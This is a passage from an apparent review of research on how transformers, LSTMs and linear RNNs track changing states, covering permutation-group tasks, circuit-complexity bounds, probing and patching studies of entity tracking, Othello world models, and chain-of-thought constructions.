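A neuron can test whether a product belongs to this block without computing the whole product. The first reshuffle moves cup 1 to position p, and the second moves the cup in position q to position 3. The product moves cup 1 to position 3 exactly when p = q. The neuron adds a number that depends on p to a number that depends on q, and the two cancel when p = q. When they don't cancel, the neuron can raise the scores of the 96 answers outside the block. Many neurons with different blocks can together single out one answer.

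*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) largely reconciled the two accounts. The four-dimensional representation has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each cup, and every reshuffle permutes them. A complete circuit has 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of these vectors. Each neuron's weights come from a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and depend only on where one cup goes, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Neither earlier account described how the neurons combine.

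The combined account also explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional irreducible representations much more often than the other. For the common one, the smallest set of vectors that the reshuffles permute has five members, so a circuit needs 25 neurons. For the rare one, the smallest set has ten members, so the circuit needs 100. Parity is a one-dimensional representation, with 1 for even reshuffles and −1 for odd ones, and its circuit needs only two neurons.

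Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. If the explanation is right, a program can use the network's structure to prove that most answers are correct without checking every pair of inputs. They trained 100 networks on S5, all of which answered every input correctly. Checking each network in full took 2.2 seconds on average, while the program based on their explanation took 0.75. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but it gave no guarantee for about half. Inspection showed that many of those didn't meet the explanation's requirements, because some of the 25 pairs were missing or the neurons didn't share a common direction.

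A program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. More worryingly, they repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, this time on a network where that account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have counted against it. Stander and colleagues had warned that a proposed mechanism remains a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

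A recent theorem also gives a reason to expect networks to learn irreducible representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised form of gradient descent on a two-layer network trained on the complete multiplication table. They prove that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation, up to complex conjugation. The theorem doesn't directly cover the networks of Wu and colleagues, because it assumes a network that squares its hidden values, while theirs set negative values to zero.

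It is still unclear whether a transformer uses such a circuit in each round of a scan, though Li and colleagues' pictures of the final states hint that it might. In a parity-first S5 network, the states formed four clusters according to the position of the first object, with two of the five positions sharing a cluster. These clusters are made of the same kind of block as in the coset account. In the S3 prism, the two states joined by each edge also form a block. However, the pictures show how the networks store a finished product, which they could have computed in some other way.

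### Reading the state layer by layer

Probes are central to this evidence, but their results can easily mislead, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. It compared transformers with recurrent networks and state-space models, all with four layers. The tasks were parity, S3 with two possible moves (a swap and a three-cycle), and the nesting depth of bracket strings with two bracket types. The networks trained on 50,000 sequences of length 40. The table gives the average accuracy of a state probe over four runs, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

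| Network | Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | parity | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | S3 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | bracket depth | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | parity | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | S3 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | bracket depth | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On parity and S3, the state becomes readable earlier in the transformer than in the LSTM, where almost none of it is readable until the last layer. Bracket depth is readable early in both models, but it becomes almost perfectly readable after one layer in the transformer and two in the LSTM. This difference between tasks motivated the study, but Jiang presents it as an observation rather than a result because an attempt to make it predictive failed. A single attention layer can count opening and closing brackets,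 so it isn't surprising that the transformer's first layer contains the depth.

A control experiment shows that the profile depends heavily on the training target. Jiang trained some transformers to output the bracket depth and others to output the type of the innermost open bracket, using the same strings. At positions where simple counts don't reveal that type, a probe of the third layer identified it 96% of the time in the networks trained on bracket type and 54% of the time in those trained on depth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

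The S3 row also doesn't fit a simple scan. Four rounds of merging in pairs can combine at most 16 moves, so a network that worked this way should be right at only 16 of the 40 positions, apart from lucky guesses. The transformer did much better. A layer could easily merge more than two elements, since two possible moves give only 16 different sequences of four. The transformer could also be using a constant-depth formula that takes all four layers. In such a shallow network, a probe that improves from layer to layer can't distinguish between these explanations.

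Jiang's main result concerns a common test of whether a network uses what a probe finds. The researcher deletes the direction in activation space that the probe relies on and measures how much the network's accuracy drops. On parity and S3, deleting this direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' above-chance accuracy. This small drop would suggest that the networks don't need the state that the probe read.

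But the deletion hadn't removed the state, because the activations also stored it in other directions. A new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then deleted directions one at a time until new probes did little better than guessing or 100 directions were gone. In the S3 transformer, this meant deleting about 96 of the 128 directions, which removed 97% of the network's accuracy above guessing. Deleting the same number of random directions removed only 4%. The network therefore did depend on the information, although the simpler test hadn't shown it.

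The patching experiments by Li and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they replace all the activations at a position, leaving no second copy there. But a probe alone would only weakly support their conclusions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* similarly found that probes could read the depth, the distance and the innermost open bracket from transformers trained on nested brackets, but that these quantities had different causal roles.

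### Nineteen automata in 2022

Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that shallow transformers can learn to imitate many finite-state machines. They trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 machines. Each sequence had 100 symbols, and the network had to output the machine's state after each one. Training runs used at most a million sequences, far too few for the networks to memorise the task. For every machine, at least one network exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The table gives the best of 20 runs for some of the machines.

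| Machine | Known to be in TC0? | 3 layers | 7 layers | 10 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on a line of nine positions | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S3 | yes | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A4 | yes | 49% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| S4 | yes | 22% | 51% | 97% | 100% |
| A5 | no | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S5 | no | 15% | 33% | 95% | 99% |

These depths do not clearly reflect the boundary of TC0. A5 is probably outside TC0 but needed only seven layers, while A4, a subgroup of A5 that lies inside TC0, needed ten. S4 and S5 needed about the same depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5 may have been easier because its 60 labels give the network more information about each product than A4's 12 labels do. At a single sequence length, such differences in training can easily outweigh the difference between constant and logarithmic depth.

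The A5 result also shows that a learned scan need not merge moves in pairs. The best six-layer network reached 98.8% accuracy on lists of 100 moves, although six rounds of pairwise merging cover only 64. The lists used only three different moves, so there are 81 possible sequences of four, and a layer could learn to combine all four moves at once.

Choosing the best of 20 runs hides how unreliable training was. On S5 with ten layers, the best run reached 95% accuracy but the median run only 59%. On parity with eight layers, the best reached 99.7% and the median 85%. The question at the time was whether gradient descent can find these solutions. The experiments showed that it can, but they didn't show that it usually does so.

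Liu and colleagues didn't try to distinguish constant-depth solutions from scans and made only a first attempt at interpretation. For the walk on a line, they found first-layer heads that spread their attention evenly, as a counting step requires, and fourth-layer heads that attended to the last time the walker was at a wall. This matches their hand-built constant-depth solution. So training can produce constant-depth shortcuts for some machines, even though Li and colleagues found none for S3.

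### Longer lists and rarer inputs

The learned shortcuts generalized poorly to other input distributions. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute parity on strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested it on strings with different proportions of 1s. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, probably because the network counts the 1s and has learned separately which counts are odd. Only about one in two billion random 100-bit training strings would have 80 or more 1s, so the network never learns whether such a count is odd. An LSTM, which needs no count because it flips a single bit at each 1, kept perfect accuracy.

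Accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training, partly because the later position encodings were new to the network. Randomly shifting the positions during training helped, but didn't restore perfect accuracy.

Jiang's transformers show the same weakness. After training on sequences of length 40, they scored 66.6% on parity and 42.1% on S3 at length 120. A network that was always right on the first 40 positions and guessed at random on the other 80 would average 66.7% and 44.4%, so the transformers seem to have learned nothing that carries over to later positions. The LSTMs were perfect on both tasks.

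Since parity and S3 are both in TC0, the circuit bound can't explain these failures. On S5, an ordinary eight-layer transformer in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) named the right final state in under 1% of lists at eight times the training length, about the rate of guessing. A variant that passes a state from each token to the next reached 97%. In the comparison by He and Wu, transformers trained on lists of up to 40 reshuffles got no list of 1,000 completely right. Both results fit the TC0 bound, but the same networks might have failed on longer lists even if the S5 task were in TC0. The eight-layer transformer, for example, also stayed at chance on parity beyond its training length.

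*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes this point more general. It divides state-tracking tasks into four levels, which correspond roughly to variables that a program sets once, variables that it can overwrite, variables whose new value depends on the old one, and arbitrary finite-state machines. S5 belongs to the last level. The paper proves that some second-level tasks fall outside the class of problems on which transformers are thought to generalise to longer inputs. Transformers can therefore fail on long inputs even when the task is much simpler than S5.

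Failures within the training range are better evidence of a limit on depth, because unfamiliar lengths can't explain them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best eight-layer network reached 52% on S5 at the length it was trained on, while 13 layers were enough for 99%. Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer networks likewise failed on A5 at lengths far below their training length, and deeper networks did better. These results are consistent with the required depth growing with the length of the list. But a network with too few layers fails in much the same way on A4, so such failures don't show which side of the TC0 boundary a task is on.

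Most of these experiments also gave the network the correct state after every move, which ordinary text rarely does. When Liu and colleagues revealed only some of the states during training on S5, transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, while LSTMs still learned the task. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* uses a setup closer to language model training, in which the network learns only by predicting the next token. It turns lists of permutations into records of an interactive programming session, where commands change the variables and occasional print statements reveal them. Transformers still failed, while linear recurrent networks that can track states succeeded.

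## How language models follow changing states in text and code

Ordinary stories and programs also describe changing states, but many are easier to follow than a list of reshuffles. Whether the TC0 bound applies can depend on whether the text's instructions name the objects they move.

### Five boxes and a spare

Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced the most influential test, the boxes task, in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. A story lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to 12 random operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains".

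They designed the task after re-examining a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas. In that study, probes of language models had identified the states of beakers of coloured liquid with about 75% accuracy. In 87.6% of those cases the beaker was either unchanged or empty, which is easy to predict. In the remaining cases, the probes were right only 3.1% of the time.

The standard boxes task is in AC0, and so is not NC1-complete, because every instruction names the objects it affects. The latest statement that mentions both the apple and Box 1 determines whether the apple is in Box 1. For example, "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" puts the apple in Box 1 whatever happened before. A constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can find the latest statement by comparing all the statements at once.

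Kim and Schuster also tested a version with instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 6", which don't name the objects. If one box is empty, three of these instructions swap the contents of two others:

| Instruction | Box 1 | Box 3 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | clock | empty |
| Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 6 | empty | clock | apple |
| Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 1 | clock | empty | apple |
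| Move the contents of Box 6 to Box 3 | clock | apple | empty |

Five full boxes and one empty box can encode S5, the group of all reshuffles of five objects. Moving k objects around a cycle takes k + 1 instructions, so any reshuffle of five objects takes at most seven. A list of 1,000 reshuffles becomes a story of at most 7,000 instructions, and tracking the contents of the boxes through such stories is NC1-hard.

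Vague names have the same effect. In another version of the task, a story may contain a big brain and a small brain, but an instruction says only "the brain" if the box holds just one brain. If five boxes each held a differently described brain, "Move the brain from Box 1 to Box 6" would reveal no more about which brain moved than "Move the contents from Box 1 to Box 6".

The usual test stories are too short for the TC0 bound to matter. Twelve operations allow at most four swaps, and an associative scan of 12 instructions takes four rounds, which easily fit into a large language model. Random instructions also rarely form swaps. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses a harder dataset with some chains. In one sample, one instruction moves a computer by name from Box B to Box E, and a later one moves "the contents of Box E" to Box F. *MET-Bench* (2025) describes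 swaps of three cups, a task that stays inside TC0 at any length.

Models nevertheless make many mistakes on these short stories. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 still named a box's contents correctly over 25% of the time after seven operations on that box. When the stories included "move contents" instructions, which don't name the objects being moved, its accuracy quickly approached that of a guessing baseline as operations accumulated. T5, a smaller model, was nearly perfect on the standard task after fine-tuning and slightly worse with these instructions. Almost all its mistakes were on examples that required interpreting the instructions. Leaving out the names makes the task harder, but the TC0 bound can't be the reason in stories this short.

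The boxes format may also understate what models can do. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on more natural narratives. Models with under a billion parameters did far better than earlier work had suggested, and people's tracking was far from perfect.

### Gathering facts at the last word

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how language models solve the boxes task. The researchers examined Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, mostly without examples in the prompt. Their stories used three operations, PUT, REMOVE and MOVE, and always named the objects.

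Most of the results concern CodeLlama, which is not good at the full task. It gave the complete contents of non-empty boxes correctly in 12.6% of cases after one operation on the box and 2.4% after seven. But the first object it named was right in 91% of stories with a single PUT and 84% of those with a single REMOVE, and most of the experiments used only cases where that first object was right. Llama did much better when the prompt included two examples, getting 91.3% right after one operation and 57.3% after seven.

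If a model keeps a record of what every box contains as it reads, that record should be present at the end of the prompt whichever box the question concerns. For each of 100 possible objects, Tang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the object's location from the activations at the last word, "the". For objects mentioned in the story, these probes stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only classified whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

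The model might instead store each box's updated contents at the instruction that changes them. Probes at the box numbers in those instructions scored 88%, but this figure is misleading because most objects are not in any given box. Only 13% of the objects that these probes placed in a box were there, compared with 57% for probes at the last word.

A third possibility is that the last position applies the relevant operations one at a time, layer by layer. If so, earlier states of the queried box should be readable in earlier layers, but they were readable at about the same layers as the final state, though less accurately. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question.

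Linear probes can miss information that a network stores in another form, so these results don't rule out every kind of running state. The results differ sharply from those of Li and colleagues, whose networks merged reshuffles over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the explicit object names make such merging unnecessary.

The circuit classes support that explanation. In this format, the latest statement about each object and box determines the answer, so a model that gathers facts in parallel could be right on stories of any length. The task is therefore not fundamentally sequential here, although Tang and colleagues call it that. CodeLlama's errors come from the particular parallel method it uses.

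### Removing an object from everywhere

CodeLlama's method for REMOVE ignores which box the instruction mentions. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for possible next words with and without a REMOVE instruction in the story. The instruction raised the scores of most objects in the story but raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. The effect was weaker but still present when the object was removed from a box other than the one in the question.

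Tang and colleagues then trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed. Within a REMOVE instruction, the probes could read a "removed" tag at both the object's name and the box number. To find out which tag the model uses, they erased the directions that the probes relied on. The model listed the removed object again when they erased these directions at the object's name in early layers, but not when they erased them at the box number.

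The tag that matters is therefore attached only to the object, and the model suppresses that object in every box. This flaw can't show up on the standard dataset because each story has only one object of each kind, so removing the jar from every box gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2.

Tang and colleagues used this account to predict failures in three new kinds of story, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer corrected such an error:

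| Story | CodeLlama: wrongly left out | CodeLlama: corrected | Llama: wrongly left out | Llama: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3, then ask about Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has a pill, then ask about Box 3 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach, put it in another box, then ask about that box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

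The hat story is a slightly unfair test because a reader might assume that the writer named the wrong box, an ambiguity the other two stories don't have. Llama almost never failed on the peach story, so it must combine the removal with the later PUT in a way that a permanent, global tag can't explain. Erasing the tag also helped CodeLlama least on this story, probably because the model still has to put the two operations in the right order.

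A constant-depth method could get all three stories right by using the latest statement about an object and a box. The latest statement about the hat and Box 3 still places the hat there, and the latest statement about the peach and its new box is the PUT. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect these errors.

It is unknown why CodeLlama relies on the object's tag. Part of the reason may be that the tag at the object's name stays strong as operations accumulate, while the tag at the box number weakens.

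### Looking up what belongs to what

PUT works differently from REMOVE. Tang and colleagues traced PUT by patching the outputs of individual attention heads. Early heads attach the object's position in the story to the box number in the same sentence. When the question repeats the box number, middle-layer heads attend to its earlier occurrence and copy the position from there to the last word. Later heads attend to the object at that position and copy its name. CodeLlama finds objects from the story's opening description in much the same way.

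Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general version of this mechanism. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in its category. At the drink's position, it stores copies of the character's and container's marks, which serve as an address. When the model processes the question, it creates matching copies, which serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information stored there. Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback.

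The model answers using two lookbacks, one that retrieves only whether the right drink came first or second, and another that retrieves the drink itself. In one story, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. In another story, Carla comes first and pours tea. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from the last position of that story into the original one. In Llama-3-70B, patching in layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from coffee to beer, which is the right answer to neither story. At those layers the patch carried only the information that the right drink came first, so the model retrieved the first drink in the original story. After layer 56 the patch carried the drink itself, and the answer became tea.

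Both studies found that the model passes positions between layers before it retrieves any names, and that it does most of this work after reading the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest this is because the question isn't yet available while the model is reading the story, so it is useful to store addresses next to information that might be needed later.

Lookbacks do not seem to explain how models handle removals. When Tang and colleagues patched position information from a REMOVE instruction, only about 15% of answers changed as they would if the model were using a lookback.

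Two lookbacks take the same number of serial steps regardless of the story's length, so they are compatible with the TC0 bound. They would not be enough for a long chain of "move the contents" instructions. To find what is in Box 3, the model would have to look up which box its contents came from, then where that box's contents came from, and so on. Merging links in pairs would shorten the search, but the number of rounds would still grow with the chain's length.

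### Permutations written as Python

Programs can force a model to compose permutations, because an assignment such as "a, b = b, a" names variables but not their values. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* with Python sessions that reshuffle the values of five variables. Each print statement reveals only some of the values, because printing all five would have let the models ignore everything earlier in the session.

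They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command was a simple swap, accuracy fell as the print statements became less frequent. When each command was an arbitrary reshuffle, the model didn't learn the task at any tested frequency of print statements.

Siems and colleagues then trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, from scratch, each with about 280 million parameters. The training sessions grew from 8 commands with a print after each to 64 commands with a print after every eighth. On sessions of 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth, only one version of DeltaNet tracked the variables reliably across five training runs.

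The two versions differ in the range of one number, β. DeltaNet stores its state as a matrix H and updates it by

H_t = (I − β k kᵀ) H_(t−1) + β k vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 that the network computes from the current token, and v carries new information. To see why β matters, take v = 0 and k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. With β = 2, the update swaps the first two rows of H. With β = 1, it replaces both rows with their average, which destroys the information about which was which. The version that failed limits β to 1, while the successful one allows values up to 2.

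β was often above 1 in the successful network, but only one of the 144 heads, in layer 12, consistently set it close to 2. Limiting the range of β in that head made the predictions much worse, while doing the same to any other head in layer 12 made no difference.

The transformer's failure is harder to attribute to the TC0 bound, because the model had 18 layers and merging 64 commands in pairs takes only six rounds. Li and colleagues' twelve-layer transformers learned to track 100 reshuffles when training supplied the arrangement after each one. The sparse printouts, or the extra work of reading code, therefore probably kept the transformer from learning a solution that it had enough layers to run.

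Real programs can also be hard to track because the text may not determine the next state. Siems and colleagues give the example of a line that swaps a and b only if a random number is below 0.5. A reader who can't see the number has to give each order a probability of one half until a print statement shows which is correct. The researchers model this as a probabilistic finite-state automaton with state reveals, a machine that moves between states at random and sometimes reveals information that rules some states out.

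After each reveal, an exact tracker has to set the probabilities of the excluded states to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The rescaling factor depends on the current probabilities, so a linear update can't apply it. Suppose states 2 and 3 each have probability 1/2. A random step moves half of each probability to state 1, and a reveal then rules out state 1. The correct probabilities are again 1/2 and 1/2, but a linear network without rescaling has 1/4 and 1/4. After another round it has 1/8 and 1/8, and eventually the numbers become too small to represent.

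Storing a separate probability for each variable and value helps, because a printout can reset an entry to 1. But an entry that no printout resets can still shrink towards zero. Siems and colleagues analyse only these two natural encodings, so they haven't proved that every linear network must fail. The difficulty is separate from the TC0 bound, since it affects even networks that follow ordinary permutations perfectly.

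### Othello boards and the phrase "world model"

The term "world model" became common in this field partly through experiments on the board game Othello, where each move can flip several of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to extend lists of moves with legal moves. Its training data contained only moves, but non-linear probes could recover the positions of the discs from its activations. Editing the activations so that the probes recovered a different board could also change the network's predictions.

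Linear probes worked poorly at first because they were trained to identify discs as black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that they succeed when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the current player's point of view. They worked even on a network with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found evidence of the board layout in seven language models.

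As with the beakers, a high probe score needs a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows. If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, a score of 0.6 is only a fifth of the way from floor to ceiling. Garg applied this method to four well-known probing studies, including the one on Othello, and found that the input text largely explained some of their claims, while others held up.

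A network that represents the Othello board accurately may not be replaying the game. An Othello game has up to 60 moves, far too many for an eight-layer network to apply one per layer. Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT computes the board with many local rules, each covering a small part of the board or a particular pattern of moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues this work by using decision trees to find neurons that follow such rules.

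The TC0 bound doesn't apply to ordinary Othello, because a game on 64 squares has a limited number of moves. More generally, the bound can't rule out that a network's activations contain the current state and that its output depends on that state. A network can compute the state after every move in parallel, as the constant-depth formula for three cups does.

The TC0 bound does limit a stronger sense of "world model", in which a network must apply the world's rules correctly to any number of events. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer with log precision can meet that standard in one pass for five boxes and a spare, or for chess moves that give only the start and end squares. The network could still have a world model that works for sequences up to some length, or one that is usually right.

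A network's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what it represents. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes networks that have and use an accurate map but behave as if it were incoherent. When two states allow the same next actions, the networks store them close together and so sometimes confuse them. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks that learned several versions of Othello. They used largely the same board representation across versions, and their behaviour where the rules agreed revealed little about how they handled the rare positions where the rules conflicted.

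## What chain of thought, more depth and recurrent layers change

The TC0 bound limits what a fixed-depth transformer can do in one pass. A model can get around it by writing tokens and reading them back, by repeating its layers more often on longer inputs, or by carrying a suitable state from token to token. Each change adds serial steps, but they make different mechanisms possible for a list of n five-cup moves:

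| Change | Serial steps available | Mechanism that can then work at every length |
|---|---|---|
| One written token per move | proportional to n | a running state in the text |
| Layers repeated about log n times | proportional to log n | an associative scan |
| Layers repeated n times | proportional to n | a running state inside the network, one move per repetition |
| Recurrent layers with suitable updates | one per token | a running state passed from token to token |

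### Writing the row after every move

Suppose a model reads 1,000 moves and then writes the row of cups that results from each move. There are only 120 possible rows, so a single token can stand for a row. To write the next row, the model needs the row it has just written and the next move. A feed-forward network can then look up the result in a table of 14,400 entries. For swaps of positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, the model writes CBADE, CBEDA and CDEBA.

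The harder part is finding the right move among the 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this by counting. In their construction, the input begins with a start marker, and the first token the model writes is the starting row. The position that holds the row after move 6 has to apply move 7. It spreads its attention evenly over the start marker and the six rows written earlier. The marker contributes 1 and each row contributes 0, so the average is 1/7. Move 7 comes after the marker and six other moves, so the same calculation at its position also gives 1/7.

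The network turns each fraction x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), which layer normalisation scales to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise, so a head that attends to the highest score retrieves move 7. Multiplying the two fractions directly would not identify the match, because the product is largest for the first move.

The number of layers does not depend on the number of moves, and the same construction works for any finite-state machine. It assumes log precision, attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions, and layer normalisation that can act on a chosen part of the vector.

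Chain of thought therefore makes sequential simulation possible again, even for a network with few layers. A 12-layer transformer can't apply 50 moves one at a time in a single pass, but it can in 50 passes. If it does simulate the moves this way, each pass should compute one transition and the written token should carry the state. A researcher can test this by changing that token.

### How many tokens are enough

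The gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n:

| Tokens written | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to n | every regular language, including the five-cup game, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

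The second row comes from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A chain of ten binary tokens has only 1,024 possible versions, so a circuit can check them all at once, keep the one in which every token is the one the transformer would have generated, and output its answer. If the number of tokens grows with log n, the number of versions grows only polynomially, and the circuit's depth stays constant. The proof uses fixed-point numbers with log precision. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved a looser limit, that such models can solve only problems that need memory proportional to log n.

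Merrill and Sabharwal obtain the last two rows by simulating a Turing machine, with one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it writes and the directions it moves. To read a tape cell, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to locate the machine's head, then retrieves the last symbol written there.

Li and colleagues instead have the transformer simulate a circuit, writing the value of one gate per token. The position encoding specifies the next gate's type and its two inputs. Attention retrieves the input values, and the feed-forward network applies the gate. The formula ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) AND ((0 OR 1) AND (1 OR 0)) has seven gates, so it takes seven tokens. The construction works with a fixed number of bits per number, but the network's weights may differ for each input length, so the resulting class includes circuit families that no single program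 can construct.

A transformer with hard attention can solve only problems in AC0 in one pass, but it can simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note. Once the chain's length is at least linear in the input length n, a slightly longer chain always makes some additional problem solvable. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n.

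Le and colleagues start from the fact that Turing machines and chains of thought can simulate each other with moderate overhead. Since Turing machines solve more problems when they have more time, chains of n^9 tokens can solve problems that chains of n tokens can't. To narrow the gap, they suppose that n and n^1.01 tokens are equally powerful. By adding blanks to the inputs, they show that n^1.01 and n^1.02 tokens would then be equally powerful too, and repeating this step eventually contradicts the first result. The theorem holds whether or not TC0 equals NC1, but it doesn't identify a natural task that needs the longer chain.

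### An automaton in the late layers

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers to predict one entry of a product of S5 elements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, which is chance for five possible answers. Using the partial products as training labels wasn't enough, but models with few layers solved the task when they could write the partial products out. Deeper networks can learn a scan for inputs of moderate length, so the result mainly shows how much written steps help a shallow network.

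In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained networks similar to GPT-2 on three groups with 60 elements, including A5, to write the state after every move. The networks were nearly perfect even on sequences 100 times as long as their number of layers. They also stayed accurate when training sequences contained only one kind of element and test sequences mixed several kinds, which makes it less likely that they relied on a shortcut based on patterns in the moves.

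Activation patching on A5 showed that the same feed-forward layers mattered at every step. The first mattered at the position of the next move, and the last few mattered at the latest written state. The final layer alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

A5 has 3,600 pairs of a previous state and a move, and 60 of them lead to each next state. Most neurons in the final feed-forward layer responded mainly to pairs that lead to one state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0% of the neurons in that layer to a state, compared with 79.6% in the layer before and 38.7% in the one before that. Two prompts activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones otherwise.

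Changing the written states gives more direct evidence of how the network uses them. Replacing the latest state with a false one reduced accuracy on the next answer to 1.7%, while replacing an older state hardly affected it. This would be expected if the network computes each state from the one before, because in a group the right move applied to a wrong state always gives a wrong result.

However, after training on lists of up to 20 moves, the network's accuracy fell from 99% at 20 moves to 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and zero at 30. An LSTM was perfect at all these lengths. The transformer had learned the transition table, but an automaton would apply the same table at any length. A researcher who found the table in the neurons would therefore still need to test whether the network can find the right move in a longer input.

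In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly left out some intermediate states during training. Probes could then decode the next three states from a single position, with later states appearing in deeper layers. A model can therefore compute some states in its written chain and others within a forward pass, so the number of written steps need not equal the number of moves.

### When training finds a chain

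Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can find a chain of thought for tasks outside TC0, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. They analyse a one-layer transformer with softmax attention and no position encodings. The input consists of clauses such as "b = g(a)", which define a new variable by applying a group element to an earlier variable's value. During training, the model sees correct intermediate answers for short problems.

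How far the solution extends to longer problems depends on what the written state contains. If exactly one group element leads from each state to any other, as when the state is the whole row of cups, a model trained on short problems is accurate on much longer ones. If the state is only the position of one cup, 24 of the 120 reshuffles lead from any given position to any other. This ambiguity makes the learned attention less focused, and the solution extends only to a constant multiple of the training length.

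Self-training can overcome this limit. The model writes its own solutions to problems twice as long as before, trains on them, and repeats. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the model eventually learns to solve problems of the maximum length. In their experiments with S5, the length it can solve also grows gradually.

Zhang and colleagues' network wrote the whole state and still failed on slightly longer lists, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly to every format. One difference is that attention can find the next clause by matching the variable names in it, while in a plain list of moves the network has to count to find its place.

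Many language models learn to reason from rewards for the final answer, without being shown correct intermediate steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed this kind of training for a one-layer transformer with linear attention that had to find the end of a chain of links. If enough training examples start near the end of the chain, the model learns to write out the chain point by point and can also solve longer examples. Without such easy examples, it almost never gets a reward, so its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

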